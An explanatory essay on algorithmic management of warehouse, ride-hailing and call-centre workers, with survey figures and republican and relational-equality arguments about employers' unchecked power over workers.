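# Domination without malice in workplaces where AI assigns, ranks and monitors tasks

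## How software assigns, ranks and monitors work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pace, price or evaluate work, or to discipline workers, with or without a human manager involved. Lee and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015 to describe how ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft managed workers they did not formally employ, according to *Algorithmic Management*, an essay reviewing the research since then. Researchers have since found the same practices in warehouses, factories, shops and call centres. The software need not be artificial intelligence. As the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) points out in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the tools vary considerably in sophistication, and a simple rule that flags anyone below 100 items an hour can lead to a worker's dismissal just as a neural network can.

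Political philosophers have offered answers on whether software that assigns, ranks and monitors work can wrong workers even if nobody means them harm and it does exactly what its designers intended. Those answers depend on who sets the target, who can change it and what a worker can do about a bad score. These details differ considerably between work in a warehouse, in a car and on a headset. In each setting, the software does some mix of the jobs that Kellogg and colleagues listed in a 2020 review: directing work (by recommending or restricting what people do), evaluating it (by recording and rating) and disciplining workers (by rewarding or replacing them).

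### A picker in a warehouse

A picker collects the goods that customers have ordered. She starts her shift by logging in to a handheld or wrist-worn scanner, which then records her name and the time with every scan. The warehouse's software uses these records, along with the waiting orders, the lorries' departure times and the shelf location of each item, to select her next item and usually her route. She walks to the shelf number shown on the screen, scans the shelf and the item, and drops the item in a box. The next shelf number then appears. She has very little say over the order of her tasks.

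The software uses a warehouse picker's scans to direct her and to measure how many items she picks per hour. It counts a long gap between two scans as idle time, and the gap looks the same in the data whether she went to the toilet, waited behind a blocked aisle, looked for a missing item or stopped to chat. The software compares her numbers with a target, and often with her colleagues', and alerts a team leader when she falls short.

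Managers or engineers still choose the target, or the formula behind it, and set the threshold for an alert. The team leader can listen to an explanation and delete the idle time, or can issue a warning. How much discretion the team leader really has is less clear. Delfanti's research on an Amazon warehouse, cited in *Algorithmic Management*, describes managers who encourage and discipline workers when algorithms prompt them to. Briken and Taylor write that Amazon's "management consists of executing decisions based on data analytics". A poor score usually leads first to a conversation, then to coaching or a written warning, and after enough warnings to dismissal. An agency worker may stop getting shifts without any warning.

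### A driver on an app

A ride-hailing driver starts work by switching the app to "online". Her phone reports her location, and the company already holds her trip history, her record of accepting and cancelling jobs, and her passengers' ratings. The software also receives incoming ride requests and data on nearby demand. It matches a request with a driver, calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay, and sends an offer that lapses within seconds. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) treats Uber's combination of dynamic pricing, task assignment and performance scoring as the textbook case because it adjusts both who works where and what they earn in real time. Software assigns food couriers' work in a similar way, but it also takes account of the restaurant's preparation time and sometimes bundles several orders into one offer.

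Unlike the picker, the driver decides when to log in and whether to take a given job, though the consequences of refusing are much disputed. Company staff write the pricing rules, set the minimum rating and handle appeals, but no one at the company looks at an individual offer before it goes out. Passengers do part of a supervisor's work by giving star ratings, but they have no supervisory training and don't have to explain their ratings. Depending on the platform, a low score can lead to fewer perks, lower priority for good jobs, a warning, or deactivation, which means the company suspends or closes the driver's account and she can no longer work through it.

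### An agent in a call centre

When a customer calls, the routing software has the caller's number, the menu option they pressed and often their account history. It also has each agent's listed skills and current status: free, on a call, writing up notes or on a break. The software connects the call to one of the agents. The agent doesn't choose the caller, and in a busy hour the next call arrives moments after the last one ends. The phone system logs how long each agent talks, keeps callers on hold and takes between calls.

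Supervisors used to listen to a handful of recorded calls per agent. Speech software can now transcribe every call and check the transcript for required phrases, such as a greeting or a legal notice, while sentiment analysis scores the emotional tone. The 15 uses of management software in the OECD's survey include assigning clients to workers and monitoring the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails".

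The agent still chooses her words within the script. Managers decide what earns marks on the scorecard and how many, and a quality reviewer, where the firm has one, can listen to the call again and change a mark. Poor marks can lead to coaching, a smaller bonus, worse shifts or formal discipline. The evidence is more open to dispute than in the warehouse, where a scan either happened or didn't. A finding that an agent sounded impatient is an inference from pitch, pace and vocabulary, and two reasonable listeners might disagree about it.

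### Conditional, high and full automation

In a 2021 review summarised in *Algorithmic Management*, Wood, a sociologist of work, sorts these systems by the role they leave to human managers. In a *conditional* system, managers are expected to step in when the software prompts them. In a *high* system, they can intervene but don't need to. In a *full* system, they cannot intervene.

Most real systems have conditional automation, including the warehouse above and a call centre where a supervisor acts on the scores. Ride-hailing is one of the rare systems with high automation. Full automation mainly marks the end of the scale, since few workplaces reach it. Even app work is mixed, since researchers have documented many human supervisors and team leaders in delivery. In a representative survey of Spain and Germany, the most common use was scheduling shifts, where the tools tend to depend on a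 manager's input.

Wood's scale is useful, but it measures only whether a manager has a place in the process. When a team leader follows every prompt, a system with conditional automation feels to the picker much like one with high automation. More automation also does not mean that people at the company have less power. Nobody at a ride-hailing firm needs to approve individual ride offers, but a few people there can change the pay formula for every driver in a city.

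### How common are these systems?

Estimates of how many workplaces use such software depend heavily on who is asked, and about what. The most recent figure comes from a Flash Eurobarometer, an opinion poll for the European Commission, published on 14 October 2026. It polled small and medium-sized enterprises and "mid-caps", the next size up, in the EU. EUbusiness's *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% already use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. The survey defined algorithmic management as digital systems that help managers organise the workforce or support their decisions about tasks, schedules, performance or staffing, including tools that only make recommendations.

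That 42% counts firms that use AI tools for any purpose, not only to manage workers. Of those firms, 47% use the tools for customer service and client relations, which is the most common use. Another 36% figure covers monitoring performance and productivity, and 30% covers logistics, planning and staff scheduling. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) presents the 36% as a share of the firms that use the tools, while EUbusiness presents it as a share of all the firms interviewed. The Brussels Times must be right, because 47% of all firms cannot use the tools for customer service if only 42% use them for anything. So about 15% of the surveyed firms (36% of 42%) monitor performance this way, and about 13% use the tools for planning and scheduling.

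When asked who makes decisions, 90% of companies said that people do, and they described only 2% of decisions as fully automated. This fits Wood's finding that most systems are conditional. These figures don't show how often people depart from the software's recommendations. The sample also excludes the largest employers, which run the best-known warehouse systems.

The OECD's numbers are much higher. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) draws on a survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, in which a mid-level manager answered for each firm. Firms counted as adopters if they had at least one of 15 tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The OECD's definition includes software that collects data about workers without processing it, so an electronic time clock could qualify.

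| Share of firms with at least one tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy, Spain (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| To instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| To monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| To evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

The loose definition doesn't fully explain the American figure. In *AI and work*, the OECD reports that 76% of US managers said their firms provide ten or more of the 15 tools. European firms most often had between three and five, and Japanese adopters typically had one. Across the six countries, more firms used software to reward good performance (23%) than to sanction poor performance (14%).

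Workers report less use of such software than managers do. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (Eurofound, 2026) uses a 2024 face-to-face survey in which 19% of employees in the EU said a computer program monitors their performance, 18% said one allocates their tasks, and 10% said one determines their working hours. These figures include anyone who said a program does so to a large extent or to some extent. The rates were highest in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport and storage.

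The figures of 79% of firms and 19% of employees can both be right because they count different things. A firm counts toward the 79% if it uses one tool in one department, whereas an employee counts toward the 19% only if a program monitors that employee and the employee knows it. The figures also come from different countries. The worker figures seem the better guide to how many people are subject to these systems, though they are probably too low wherever monitoring is invisible. They also leave out most app drivers and couriers because they cover only employees.

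### Employees and contractors

An employee works under an employer's direction for a wage. In most rich countries, the law gives employees a minimum wage, limits on hours, paid leave, the right to bargain collectively and some protection against unfair dismissal, though most US states provide very little protection against dismissal. An independent contractor is legally a small business. Contractors pay their own costs, may work for competitors and may turn jobs down, and the contract largely determines how the relationship ends. Pickers and call-centre agents are mostly employees, sometimes of an agency or an outsourcing firm. Platforms have mostly signed up their drivers and couriers as contractors.

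*Algorithmic Management* recounts that the platforms described themselves as technology companies whose neutral infrastructure connected two sets of "entrepreneurs". Research on how the apps assign, price and score work did much to undermine that description. Courts in many countries give more weight to the control a company actually exercises than to the label on the contract, so how the software works becomes evidence. The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further by creating what the European Commission, in *Future of Work in Europe*, calls a rebuttable presumption of employment. Once the facts point to control, the platform has to prove that the worker is not an employee.

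Employee status doesn't bring every protection, however. The directive also contains rules on data use, human oversight and the review of automated decisions, but Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) stress in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that these rules apply only to platform work. A warehouse picker with a permanent contract has the minimum wage and paid leave that a courier may lack. But the picker has to rely on general data-protection law and the EU's AI Act for any say over the scanner, and neither covers every tool.

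### Four different complaints

Suppose the picker receives a warning for low productivity and thinks it unjust. She could mean several things by "unjust", and they call for different remedies.

She might suspect ill will, for example that her manager wants to get rid of a union organiser and is using the idle-time report as an excuse. If so, the manager is at fault, and the remedy is to stop the manager.

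Another possible complaint is bias. A target that takes no account of pregnancy or disability is harder for some people to meet than others, and speech software in a call centre might mark down an unfamiliar accent. This can happen without anyone intending it. Auditors can look for bias by comparing results across groups, and engineers can often reduce it.

Error is a simpler problem. If a scanner loses its connection for ten minutes, for example, the software may record the worker as idle for that time. Better equipment helps prevent such errors, and a manager with the authority to change the record can correct them.

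Even if the scanner works, the target is the same for everyone and suits everyone equally well, and the team leader is kind, the company can still raise the target on Monday. The picker has no vote on the target, no one to appeal to about it, and no other job within reach that pays as well. More accurate software wouldn't resolve her complaint, which is about the company's unchecked power. If anything, it would make that power more effective. Surveys suggest that this lack of influence is common. In a Finnish study for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with their employer's communication about algorithms or felt able to influence decisions on their use.

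"Domination without malice" is a name for this last complaint. A sceptic can fairly reply that the company has not raised the target, may never do so, and has so far treated the picker well, so it is hard to see what is wrong. Political philosophers have tried to explain the wrong in two ways. In the republican tradition, domination means being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices, without control over how they use it. Relational equality is the view that equality concerns people standing as equals, without superiors and inferiors, and not only who gets what.

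## The republican case: power can dominate without being abused

Republicans would tell the sceptic that a company can wrong the picker without raising her target. Their usual example is a slave with a kindly master. He never beats her, gives her no orders and lets her come and go as she likes. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, this slave is free. Even Kandiyali (2022), who criticises republican writing on work in *Should socialists be republicans?*, finds it plausible that calling her free would be absurd. She can do as she likes only for as long as her master allows it. As Hamilton (2025) points out in *Digital Domination*, she will probably also shape her behaviour to suit him because she expects him to step in if she doesn't, so he can control her without doing anything.

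The tradition takes its name from the Roman republic. In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Pettit (2026) explains that Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on the will of a *dominus*, or master. A free person could choose without anyone's permission. Pettit, who has led the revival of this idea since the 1990s, finds the same dependence in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Torvald would still have that power even if he were full of goodwill and regretted having it.

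### Interference, penalties and control

Put formally, B dominates A if B can interfere with A's choices in ways that A cannot control.

Pettit counts four things as interference: removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it to her, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Attaching a penalty to an option is a way of replacing it. If A can choose among X, Y and Z, and B attaches a penalty to Z, A can still pick Z, but only with the penalty, an option Pettit calls "Z-minus". Suppose a picker can keep scanning, ask for a break, or simply stop for two minutes to stretch her back. If the company starts docking pay for idle time, she can still stretch, but not without losing pay. In his 2012 book *On the People's Terms*, Pettit counts this as interference however slight the penalty.

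A company exercises power when it docks a worker's pay, but it dominates her as long as it could dock her pay and she has no control over whether it does.

Older texts use "arbitrary" where newer ones use "uncontrolled". In the 1990s Pettit described power as arbitrary when nothing forced its holder to track the interests of the people under it, as those people would state them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls his later change of wording wise, because readers tend to contrast arbitrary power with power that has good reasons behind it. The change matters for software. A target that engineers calculate from millions of scans and apply equally to everyone isn't arbitrary in the everyday sense and may be sensible, but it is still uncontrolled if the pickers have no means of changing it. Some republicans resist this conclusion. Frank Lovett, for example, has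 argued that public and reliably enforced rules can be enough to prevent domination, even if the people under them didn't write them.

Pettit and Lovett do agree that a master's self-restraint does not remedy domination. A master who resolves to be gentle can change his mind, so the check has to come from outside him.

### From the master's house to the firm

Pettit gives the example of an employer who can fire people for speaking out for or against the government, but who lets them say what they like at election time. The workers then have latitude, but republicans don't call it liberty because the workers speak only with the employer's permission.

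American labour republicans of the nineteenth century went much further. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch, who has written their history, finds three complaints in their work, and *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) takes these as its starting point. The first is that workers must work for some employer to live, which Gourevitch calls structural domination. The second is that this need lets employers largely dictate the labour contract. The third is that once work begins, the boss decides who does what, judges how well they did it and hands out rewards and punishments.

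An employer can dominate a worker when setting the contract or during the work itself, and the two are easily confused. A picker might negotiate a good hourly wage and still have no say over how many items she must pick each hour. Breen and Hirvonen (2022), in *Workplace Democracy and Republican Freedom*, list what managers typically decide during the work: its pace and intensity, production targets, rest time, dress and surveillance. They accept that many employers won't use this discretion oppressively, since doing so is inefficient and bad for a firm's reputation. For a republican, it still matters that employers could use it oppressively.

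Republicans disagree about what would remove the domination. Nien-hê Hsieh wants workers to have a right to contest managers' decisions, including before managers make them, but would leave the final decision with managers because firms need managers to have discretion. Iñigo González-Ricoy wants regulations that narrow that discretion, together with a democratic voice for workers in running the firm. Pettit puts more weight on being able to leave. He has argued that in a well-functioning labour market, nobody would be at the mercy of any particular master. As Muldoon and Raekstad note, Pettit disagrees with the labour republicans about how capitalist economies work, though they share his concept of freedom.

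### How software enlarges a manager's power

Muldoon and Raekstad call it algorithmic domination when someone is subject to a dominating power and an algorithm directly determines, wholly or in part, how that power operates. "Directly" means that the algorithm can instruct the worker without a person having to interpret the instruction or make a decision in between. A ride offer clearly qualifies, as does the next shelf number on a picker's scanner. When a low-productivity alert goes to a team leader, who then decides whether to issue a warning, the domination is of a more ordinary kind, assisted by software. The same picker can therefore be subject to both kinds in one shift. In both cases, Muldoon and Raekstad attribute the power to the company's owners and managers, who chose the system and keep it running.

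They argue that software enlarges three powers that managers already had.

**Information.** The apps record nearly everything a worker does but tell her very little. Rosenblat and Stark found in 2016 that Uber showed drivers a passenger's rating but not the destination, so a driver had to accept or refuse a trip without knowing where it would leave her. Workers who write in with questions often get a template reply, and may not know whether a person or a program made the decision. They swap theories on WhatsApp about where and when to work, while the company has analysts and all the data. Withholding a destination doesn't clearly count as interference on Pettit's list, which includes misrepresenting an option but not keeping quiet about it. The argument works better as one about control, because a driver can hardly contest a decision if she can't find out how the company reached it.

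A human manager can watch only so many people at once, whereas software can watch them all, reprice every job in real time, and adjust offers to each worker's past behavior. Muldoon and Raekstad reason that if a company's domination of its workers grows with its ability to interfere, and the software increases that ability, then workers under the software suffer more domination. The inference is valid, but it assumes that every price change is interference. A bonus for driving on Friday night makes an option better, and Pettit's account is mainly about making options worse. The argument is stronger where the platform can also cut the pay for ordinary trips or withdraw a bonus that drivers have come to rely on.

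Star ratings put workers under customers' power as well as the company's. A driver in the 2015 study by Lee and colleagues described being "at the mercy of random people", and participants feared for their jobs once their score fell below 4.7 out of 5. High scores can bring guaranteed hourly pay or promotion to mentor. Some workers have lost their accounts without warning or any right to contest the decision.

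Muldoon and Raekstad distinguish the amount of domination workers face from its harshness. Losing information and channels for complaint increases the amount of domination, because workers control less. Taking managers out of daily contact makes domination harsher, because a supervisor on the spot will often make concessions that workers don't get from an app.

Muldoon and Raekstad doubt that companies would keep a promise to behave better, because self-regulation has failed in other industries with low-paid workers and because companies profit from the control. A decent company could prove these predictions wrong. But Muldoon and Raekstad also argue that even a company that kept its promise would have as much power over its workers as before, because it would have promised only to use that power differently.

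The platforms' own defence also appeals to freedom: drivers choose when, where and how much to work. Hickson (2023), in *Freedom, domination and the gig economy*, argues that this idea of freedom hides serious threats to gig workers' liberty. In a shorter piece, *Freedom for Uber Drivers?*, Hickson adds that the potential for interference makes a driver unfree even if she avoids all actual interference. A driver who can choose her hours may therefore still be unfree in this sense if the company can change her pay at will.

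Much of what such software does to a worker is minor. Tom O'Shea, writing about disability, coined "micro-domination" for a power to impose decisions that are individually "too minor to be contested in a court or a tribunal" but add up to a major effect on someone's life. John Danaher later applied the idea to algorithms that nudge people's behaviour. It also fits the warehouse. Suppose the software could dock a picker two minutes' pay each time it registers a gap between scans. No lawyer would take a case about two minutes' pay, but fifteen such deductions in a shift would cost the picker half an hour's pay.

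### An employer who has never used the penalty

Suppose Marta packs boxes for a small firm. The firm's software records that she packs about 80 an hour, while the average is 100. In the software's settings, the owner can switch on a rule that takes the Saturday shift, worth £100, away from anyone who averages under 90 for a week. The owner likes Marta and has left the rule off for three years, but Marta knows it is there.

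On the non-interference view, Marta is free to work at her own pace because nobody has stopped or threatened her. A republican would agree that the option is still Z and has not become Z-minus, but only because the owner leaves a switch alone, and Marta has no say over it. So she may well come in when she is ill, or put off asking for a rise. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Even if Marta is brave and defers to nobody, she does not fully pass, because she still has a reason to defer.

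Changing one detail at a time shows what the republican definition depends on.

| Change to the story | Does the owner still dominate Marta through the rule? |
|---|---|
| The owner promises never to use it | Yes. He can break the promise. |
| Marta doesn't know the rule exists | Yes. She can lack control over a power without knowing about it. |
| The owner doesn't know the rule exists | No, according to Pettit. He will gain the power when he finds the setting. |
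| The staff must agree before anyone switches it on | Much less, though her colleagues could outvote her. |
| The only penalty is a grey icon on her own screen | Probably not. The penalty is trivial. |

Uninstalling the software wouldn't free Marta either if the owner could still cut her shifts by hand, even though doing it by hand would take more work.

It is odd that Marta's freedom should depend on whether the owner knows what the software can do. Pettit reasons that people who don't know they have the means to interfere can't yet interfere at will. That seems fair for one owner and one setting, but it is harder to apply to a large company where no single person knows everything the software can do.

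### Does the definition condemn too much?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny calls the republican view "possibilism" in a 2023 book that Pettit answers at length. Kolodny argues that if an unused power is enough for domination, then everyone is dominated all the time, because any group strong enough to stop you could in principle band together and do it. Marta's neighbours, for example, could barricade her front door. If that possibility means that they dominate her, then her complaint against the owner is no more serious than a complaint against her neighbours.

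Pettit replies that Kolodny confuses two kinds of possibility. It is possible *for* the owner to cut Marta's shifts, because he exists, has the means and knows it. With the neighbours, it is only possible *that* a group with such a power will form. Pettit and Lovett contrast this with a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows that the others would back him in telling a newcomer to get out, the group already has power over the newcomer, which an ordinary roomful of strangers does not.

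This reply seems right, and it preserves the workplace case, since a firm is a highly organised group. It doesn't address individuals who could interfere alone, such as a very strong neighbour or a gifted talker who could charm people out of their savings. For these cases, Pettit relies on two limits. First, domination of a person, as opposed to domination of a particular choice, concerns the basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as associating with others, moving home and obtaining material resources. Second, people need enough security to pass the eyeball test, not protection from every trivial penalty. Laws and social norms can provide that security without making interference impossible.

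Those limits are a problem for the labour republicans. Two minutes of idle time doesn't sound like a basic liberty, and the deduction sounds trivial. But if republicans exempt trivial penalties one by one, they exempt most of what a scanner does. O'Shea's idea suggests judging the power by everything it could do over a month, not by one deduction. That seems the better way to apply the test, and the power to end someone's job is far from trivial either way. Even so, "uncontrolled power over choices" doesn't settle the matter alone, because someone has to judge which powers are serious enough to count.

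In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) also argues that defining domination as a mere capacity either covers far too much or reduces to a view about actual interference. She instead ties domination to the laws, norms and hierarchies that support a power. Unlike a mugger, who merely has an opportunity, a slaveholder has the backing of a social order. An employer meets this stricter test quite easily, because property and employment law support its authority over the work.

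Other critics accept that unused power can matter but think, as *Being Free, Feeling Free* reports, that freedom depends on how probable interference is. On this view, Marta would be very nearly free after three lenient years. Lovett and Pettit say in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that they don't object to considering probability, and that institutions should make protection from interference as probable as possible. But Pettit holds that being under someone's power is a separate ground for concern, however small the odds of interference. Neither side can prove this point. Whether someone agrees with Pettit will depend on whether they think the slave remains unfree when her master is certain to stay kind.

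### Would another idea of freedom explain the same wrong?

Kandiyali argues that socialists can make many of their complaints without republicanism. If a boss searches workers as they leave or makes them wear nappies so that they needn't take toilet breaks, negative liberty is enough to explain what is wrong. It is harder to explain in those terms what is wrong with power the boss doesn't use. Defenders of negative liberty can say that freedom requires *predictable* non-interference, but their view then loses some of its attractive simplicity. Positive liberty, which means being the author of your own decisions, makes the workplace easier to criticise, since the decisions there aren't the worker's own. Kandiyali nevertheless concedes that republican freedom is the most suitable basis for a complaint about an employer's power at work.

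Breen and Hirvonen value non-domination because people want to govern their own lives, so they treat autonomy as the deeper value. If generous exit rights reduced domination as well as a voice at work did, a pure republican would have no reason to insist on a voice, but Breen and Hirvonen still would, because they regard being heard as part of being an equal citizen.

In *Freedom under algorithms*, Donoghue (2025) applies a feminist theory of the "choosing subject" to algorithmic management. On this theory, people express who they are through their choices, which requires that they can reasonably foresee what those choices will lead to. A diner who always orders the healthiest dish but receives a random one each time has no real choice, even with a menu. Donoghue argues that algorithmic management puts workers in a similar position.

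Machine-learning systems adapt to changing conditions, and the better they adapt, the harder they are to predict. Donoghue interviewed couriers in the UK who described deactivations "for no reason" and jobs that stopped coming without explanation. Donoghue calls this "managerial randomness", while accepting that the software isn't literally random. Explanations don't help much if they come afterwards. A driver might learn that three more trips on Friday would have earned her a £75 bonus, but by next Friday the system may work differently.

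The other reason is that people can read a human manager, even a bad one, and wait for a better day to ask for time off. One Amazon Flex courier, sent into central London on a first shift, returned a dozen or so parcels to the depot because it had grown too late to ring doorbells. An apparently automated email the next day said that Amazon expected couriers to try to deliver every parcel. The courier wrote back asking for some leniency as a beginner and, as the courier recalled, was told that the circumstances didn't matter. Most people would expect a human supervisor to understand that it was late and that a new courier was nervous.

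The courier's story doesn't rule out that a person wrote the second email. Donoghue's interviews also compare self-employed couriers with employees who had a union, access to employment tribunals and, in one collective agreement, a ban on using tracking data for targeted discipline. Much of the difference between the groups may come from those protections rather than the software.

Donoghue doesn't present this account as a replacement for the republican one, and the two concern different wrongs. Marta can foresee her week as long as the owner is lenient, so there is little to object to on Donoghue's theory. A fixed pay formula would also answer much of Donoghue's complaint, even if the company had written it alone and could rewrite it next year. Conversely, drivers who owned their platform might vote for a pricing model that none of them could predict, and so lose foresight without having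 a master.

On the apps, though, the unpredictability may itself result from uncontrolled power. Donoghue treats it as unavoidable because a service like Uber needs sophisticated models. That may be true of matching drivers with passengers, but it is less convincing for pay. The ADCU, a British drivers' union, has asked for a flat £2.50 a mile plus 50p a minute, which drivers could work out in their heads. Uber alone decides whether to replace its current formula with that one.

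## The relational-equality case: being ranked and commanded as an inferior

Relational egalitarians think a person can have a complaint about being treated as an inferior even where her freedom is secure. Suppose Uber accepted the union's flat rate and signed a contract never to change it without the drivers' consent. Republican theorists would then have few objections left about pay, but a driver might still object to her standing relative to the people she deals with. Staff she never meets decide what counts as good service, strangers score her on it, and nobody asks her whether the standard makes sense.

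The best-known statement of the view is Elizabeth Anderson's *What is the Point of Equality?* (1999). It criticises the "luck egalitarians", who, as Arneson (1999) describes them, want justice to remove as far as possible the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. Anderson thought they had lost sight of what egalitarians used to fight for. In a passage that Fish and Stark (2022) quote in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, she gives egalitarian justice the negative aim of ending oppression and the positive aim of creating a community whose members "stand in relations of equality to others". A luck egalitarian would ask whether a picker's low pay is her own fault, and Anderson would also ask whom the picker has to obey.

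### Command, esteem and standing

In later work, Anderson distinguishes three kinds of hierarchy. In a hierarchy of command, superiors give orders that inferiors cannot question. In a hierarchy of esteem, superiors look down on inferiors and expect signs of deference. In a hierarchy of standing, other people give weight to the superiors' interests and feel free to neglect everyone else's. The word "command" appears in emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019), a blog series on one of her essays; elsewhere Anderson writes "authority" or "power".

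The three usually go together, but Anderson's *Durable Social Hierarchies*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, describes an exception. Under the old English law of marriage, a woman who married into wealth enjoyed more esteem than any labourer, yet had no power against her husband.

All three can occur in one warehouse. The picker gets her orders from a scanner and can't answer back. A screen in the canteen might list the slowest pickers in red. And the planners who built the routing model may have included the lorries' departure times but not her bad back. They need not have meant her any harm, since it may not have occurred to anyone to include it. Anderson thinks the word "discrimination" implies too much intent for this sort of neglect, and that an institution can neglect people without anyone in it discriminating.

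Equal treatment would not be enough either. Anderson remarks that workers who are refused toilet breaks would not be satisfied if their bosses had to go without too. Fish and Stark make a related point with a mathematical model of a job market in which each firm offers a candidate low wages because it believes the other firms would do the same. No firm dislikes her, and she may be as well qualified as people who get better offers. The usual computational fairness tests don't rule this out, partly because a system can pass them by treating everybody equally badly. The model shows only that such a case is possible, but it is a reason not to treat a clean bias audit as proof that nobody is subordinate.

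### Firms as private governments

Anderson applied the argument to the workplace in her 2015 lectures, *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, which became her 2017 book *Private Government*. She describes the ordinary American workplace as an imagined society, a "communist dictatorship" in which nearly everyone has a superior to obey. Orders can change without notice, surveillance is widespread, and the government may regulate the movements and speech of the lowest ranks for most of the day. It owns all the equipment and plans all production. It can't imprison anyone, so its usual punishment is exile.

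She uses "government" to mean any arrangement in which some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. A government is private when those in charge treat their orders, and the reasons for them, as none of their subjects' business. A club's government is private from outsiders but public to its members, who can attend meetings and hold the officers to account. A warehouse's government is private from its own pickers if they have no say in how the warehouse runs.

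The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had denied that employers have any such authority. They argued that an employer telling a typist to type a letter is like a customer telling a grocer to sell him tuna, since either side can stop dealing with the other. Anderson replies that the grocer remains independent after selling the tuna, but the typist has to go wherever her labour goes, so whoever buys it gets command over her. She adds that being free to leave does not remove the employer's authority, just as Mussolini was still a dictator although Italians could emigrate.

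"Dictatorship" is a strong word, and Anderson qualifies it. Firms have weaker punishments than states and are usually easier to leave, and market pressure, custom and decency keep most employers from using all their power. Her description also depends heavily on weak American protection against dismissal. It fits German firms with co-determination much less well, and she praises the German system for giving workers a voice. But what she writes about movement and speech also describes work directed by a scanner or a call-centre script. Fish and Stark argue that digital surveillance and machine learning strengthen private government further.

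### What makes a hierarchy tolerable?

Anderson accepts that firms need managers, so she needs a way to tell acceptable authority from unacceptable authority. Kolodny, the critic of republicanism, offers the most detailed one. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that people have "claims against inferiority", meaning claims not to stand below another person in a social hierarchy of unequal power, authority or regard. Regard covers respect, courtesy and willingness to serve someone's interests. The superior must be a person, or a "natural individual", as Kolodny (2022) puts it in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*. So a worker cannot be inferior to a piece of software, and the worker's complaint must be about the people who use it.

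Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, objects that Kolodny never says which interest claims against inferiority protect, or why having a boss and getting less respect should be wrong in the same way. Kolodny (2024), writing about *The Pecking Order*, calls the case for such claims cumulative, because many familiar objections, such as those to discrimination and corruption, are hard to explain without them. This argument won't persuade anyone who is ready to give up those objections.

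Many inequalities are harmless, and Kolodny explains this with "tempering factors", which make an inequality count for less or for nothing. To see how they work, take a call centre where software ranks forty agents, updates the ranking after every call, and shows it to managers, who use it to assign shifts.

Some of the factors limit how far an inequality reaches. A driving examiner has power over a learner, but only for one test and only over her driving. The call-centre ranking never ends, and although it covers only calls, the score for tone affects an agent's manner and the shifts affect her evenings. It would also count in the firm's favour if she could avoid the ranking without loss, but she would have to give up the job.

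Wilson (2024), reviewing *The Pecking Order*, singles out another factor, whether the two people are also equals in some other relationship. An agent and a team leader who play in the same football team are equals as teammates. The agent is unlikely to have any such relationship with an analytics department in another city, beyond living under the same laws.

The next two factors are whether the hierarchy serves purposes beyond somebody's personal wishes, and whether officeholders have only as much discretion as those purposes require. The software may do rather well on both. Callers need prompt help, managers need to know who is struggling, and a fixed formula stops a team leader from saving the best shifts for friends. But whoever chooses the formula may have all the discretion that the team leader has lost.

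Finally, it matters whom the person in charge is accountable to. Kolodny thinks a citizen need not be a minister's inferior if the people as a whole control the minister and the citizen has as much chance as anyone to influence what the people decide. According to Wilson, control involves choosing who holds the office, being able to overrule them, and giving them directions they follow. In the call centre, the team leader answers to a manager, the manager to directors and the directors to the owners, but no one in that chain answers to the agents.

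Workers do have a vote in general elections, however, and elected legislators make the laws that bind the firm. Kolodny raised this point in a comment on Anderson's lectures. According to Macedo's introduction to *Private Government*, Kolodny gave three reasons to think a boss is less troubling than an unaccountable ruler: a job is easier to leave than a country, people consent to it more fully, and workplaces are ultimately under democratic control. He left open how troubling a boss's power remains. Anderson answered that firms need hierarchy but not unaccountable authority, and that some autonomy at work is a basic human need.

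The democratic route works for a minimum wage, but much less well for the weight a formula gives to tone of voice, which a manager can change at any time. Giving the agents a vote on their manager wouldn't fully solve the problem, because, as Sharp observes, a million bondsmen who elect their next master are still bondsmen. So this ranking could pass Kolodny's tests on reasons and discretion if the firm designed it carefully, but it does badly on time and accountability.

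### Judging the judge

Another argument is about what the worker can do in return. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, mostly defend replacing officials' discretion with automated systems, but they also try to explain why many people would hate to be sentenced by a machine. They begin with Aristotle's idea that citizens take turns ruling and being ruled. People who will have to live under their own decisions have a reason not to make overly harsh ones.

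In Anderson's history, masters before the Industrial Revolution worked beside their journeymen, so they could only set a pace they would put up with themselves. By contrast, an engineer who raises a warehouse's picking target doesn't have to work at the new pace.

Sparks and Jayaram don't rely on this version, because judges rarely stand trial themselves. They also think it isn't enough to meet the weaker condition that judge and judged could have had each other's places, because a society that picked its lifelong rulers by lot would meet it, and nobody would call that society democratic.

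Sparks and Jayaram instead propose that the roles of judge and judged should reverse. An official judges a citizen, and the citizen can then blame or resent the official, who can be hurt by it. Part of the inequality of a caste system is that the lower castes may not reproach the upper ones. Blame also gives people some influence, since an official who has to face them may listen. People can criticise a program, but it makes little sense to resent one. They can blame its designers, who can often reply that they couldn't have foreseen the case at hand. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure whether criticism without blame is enough between citizens and the state.

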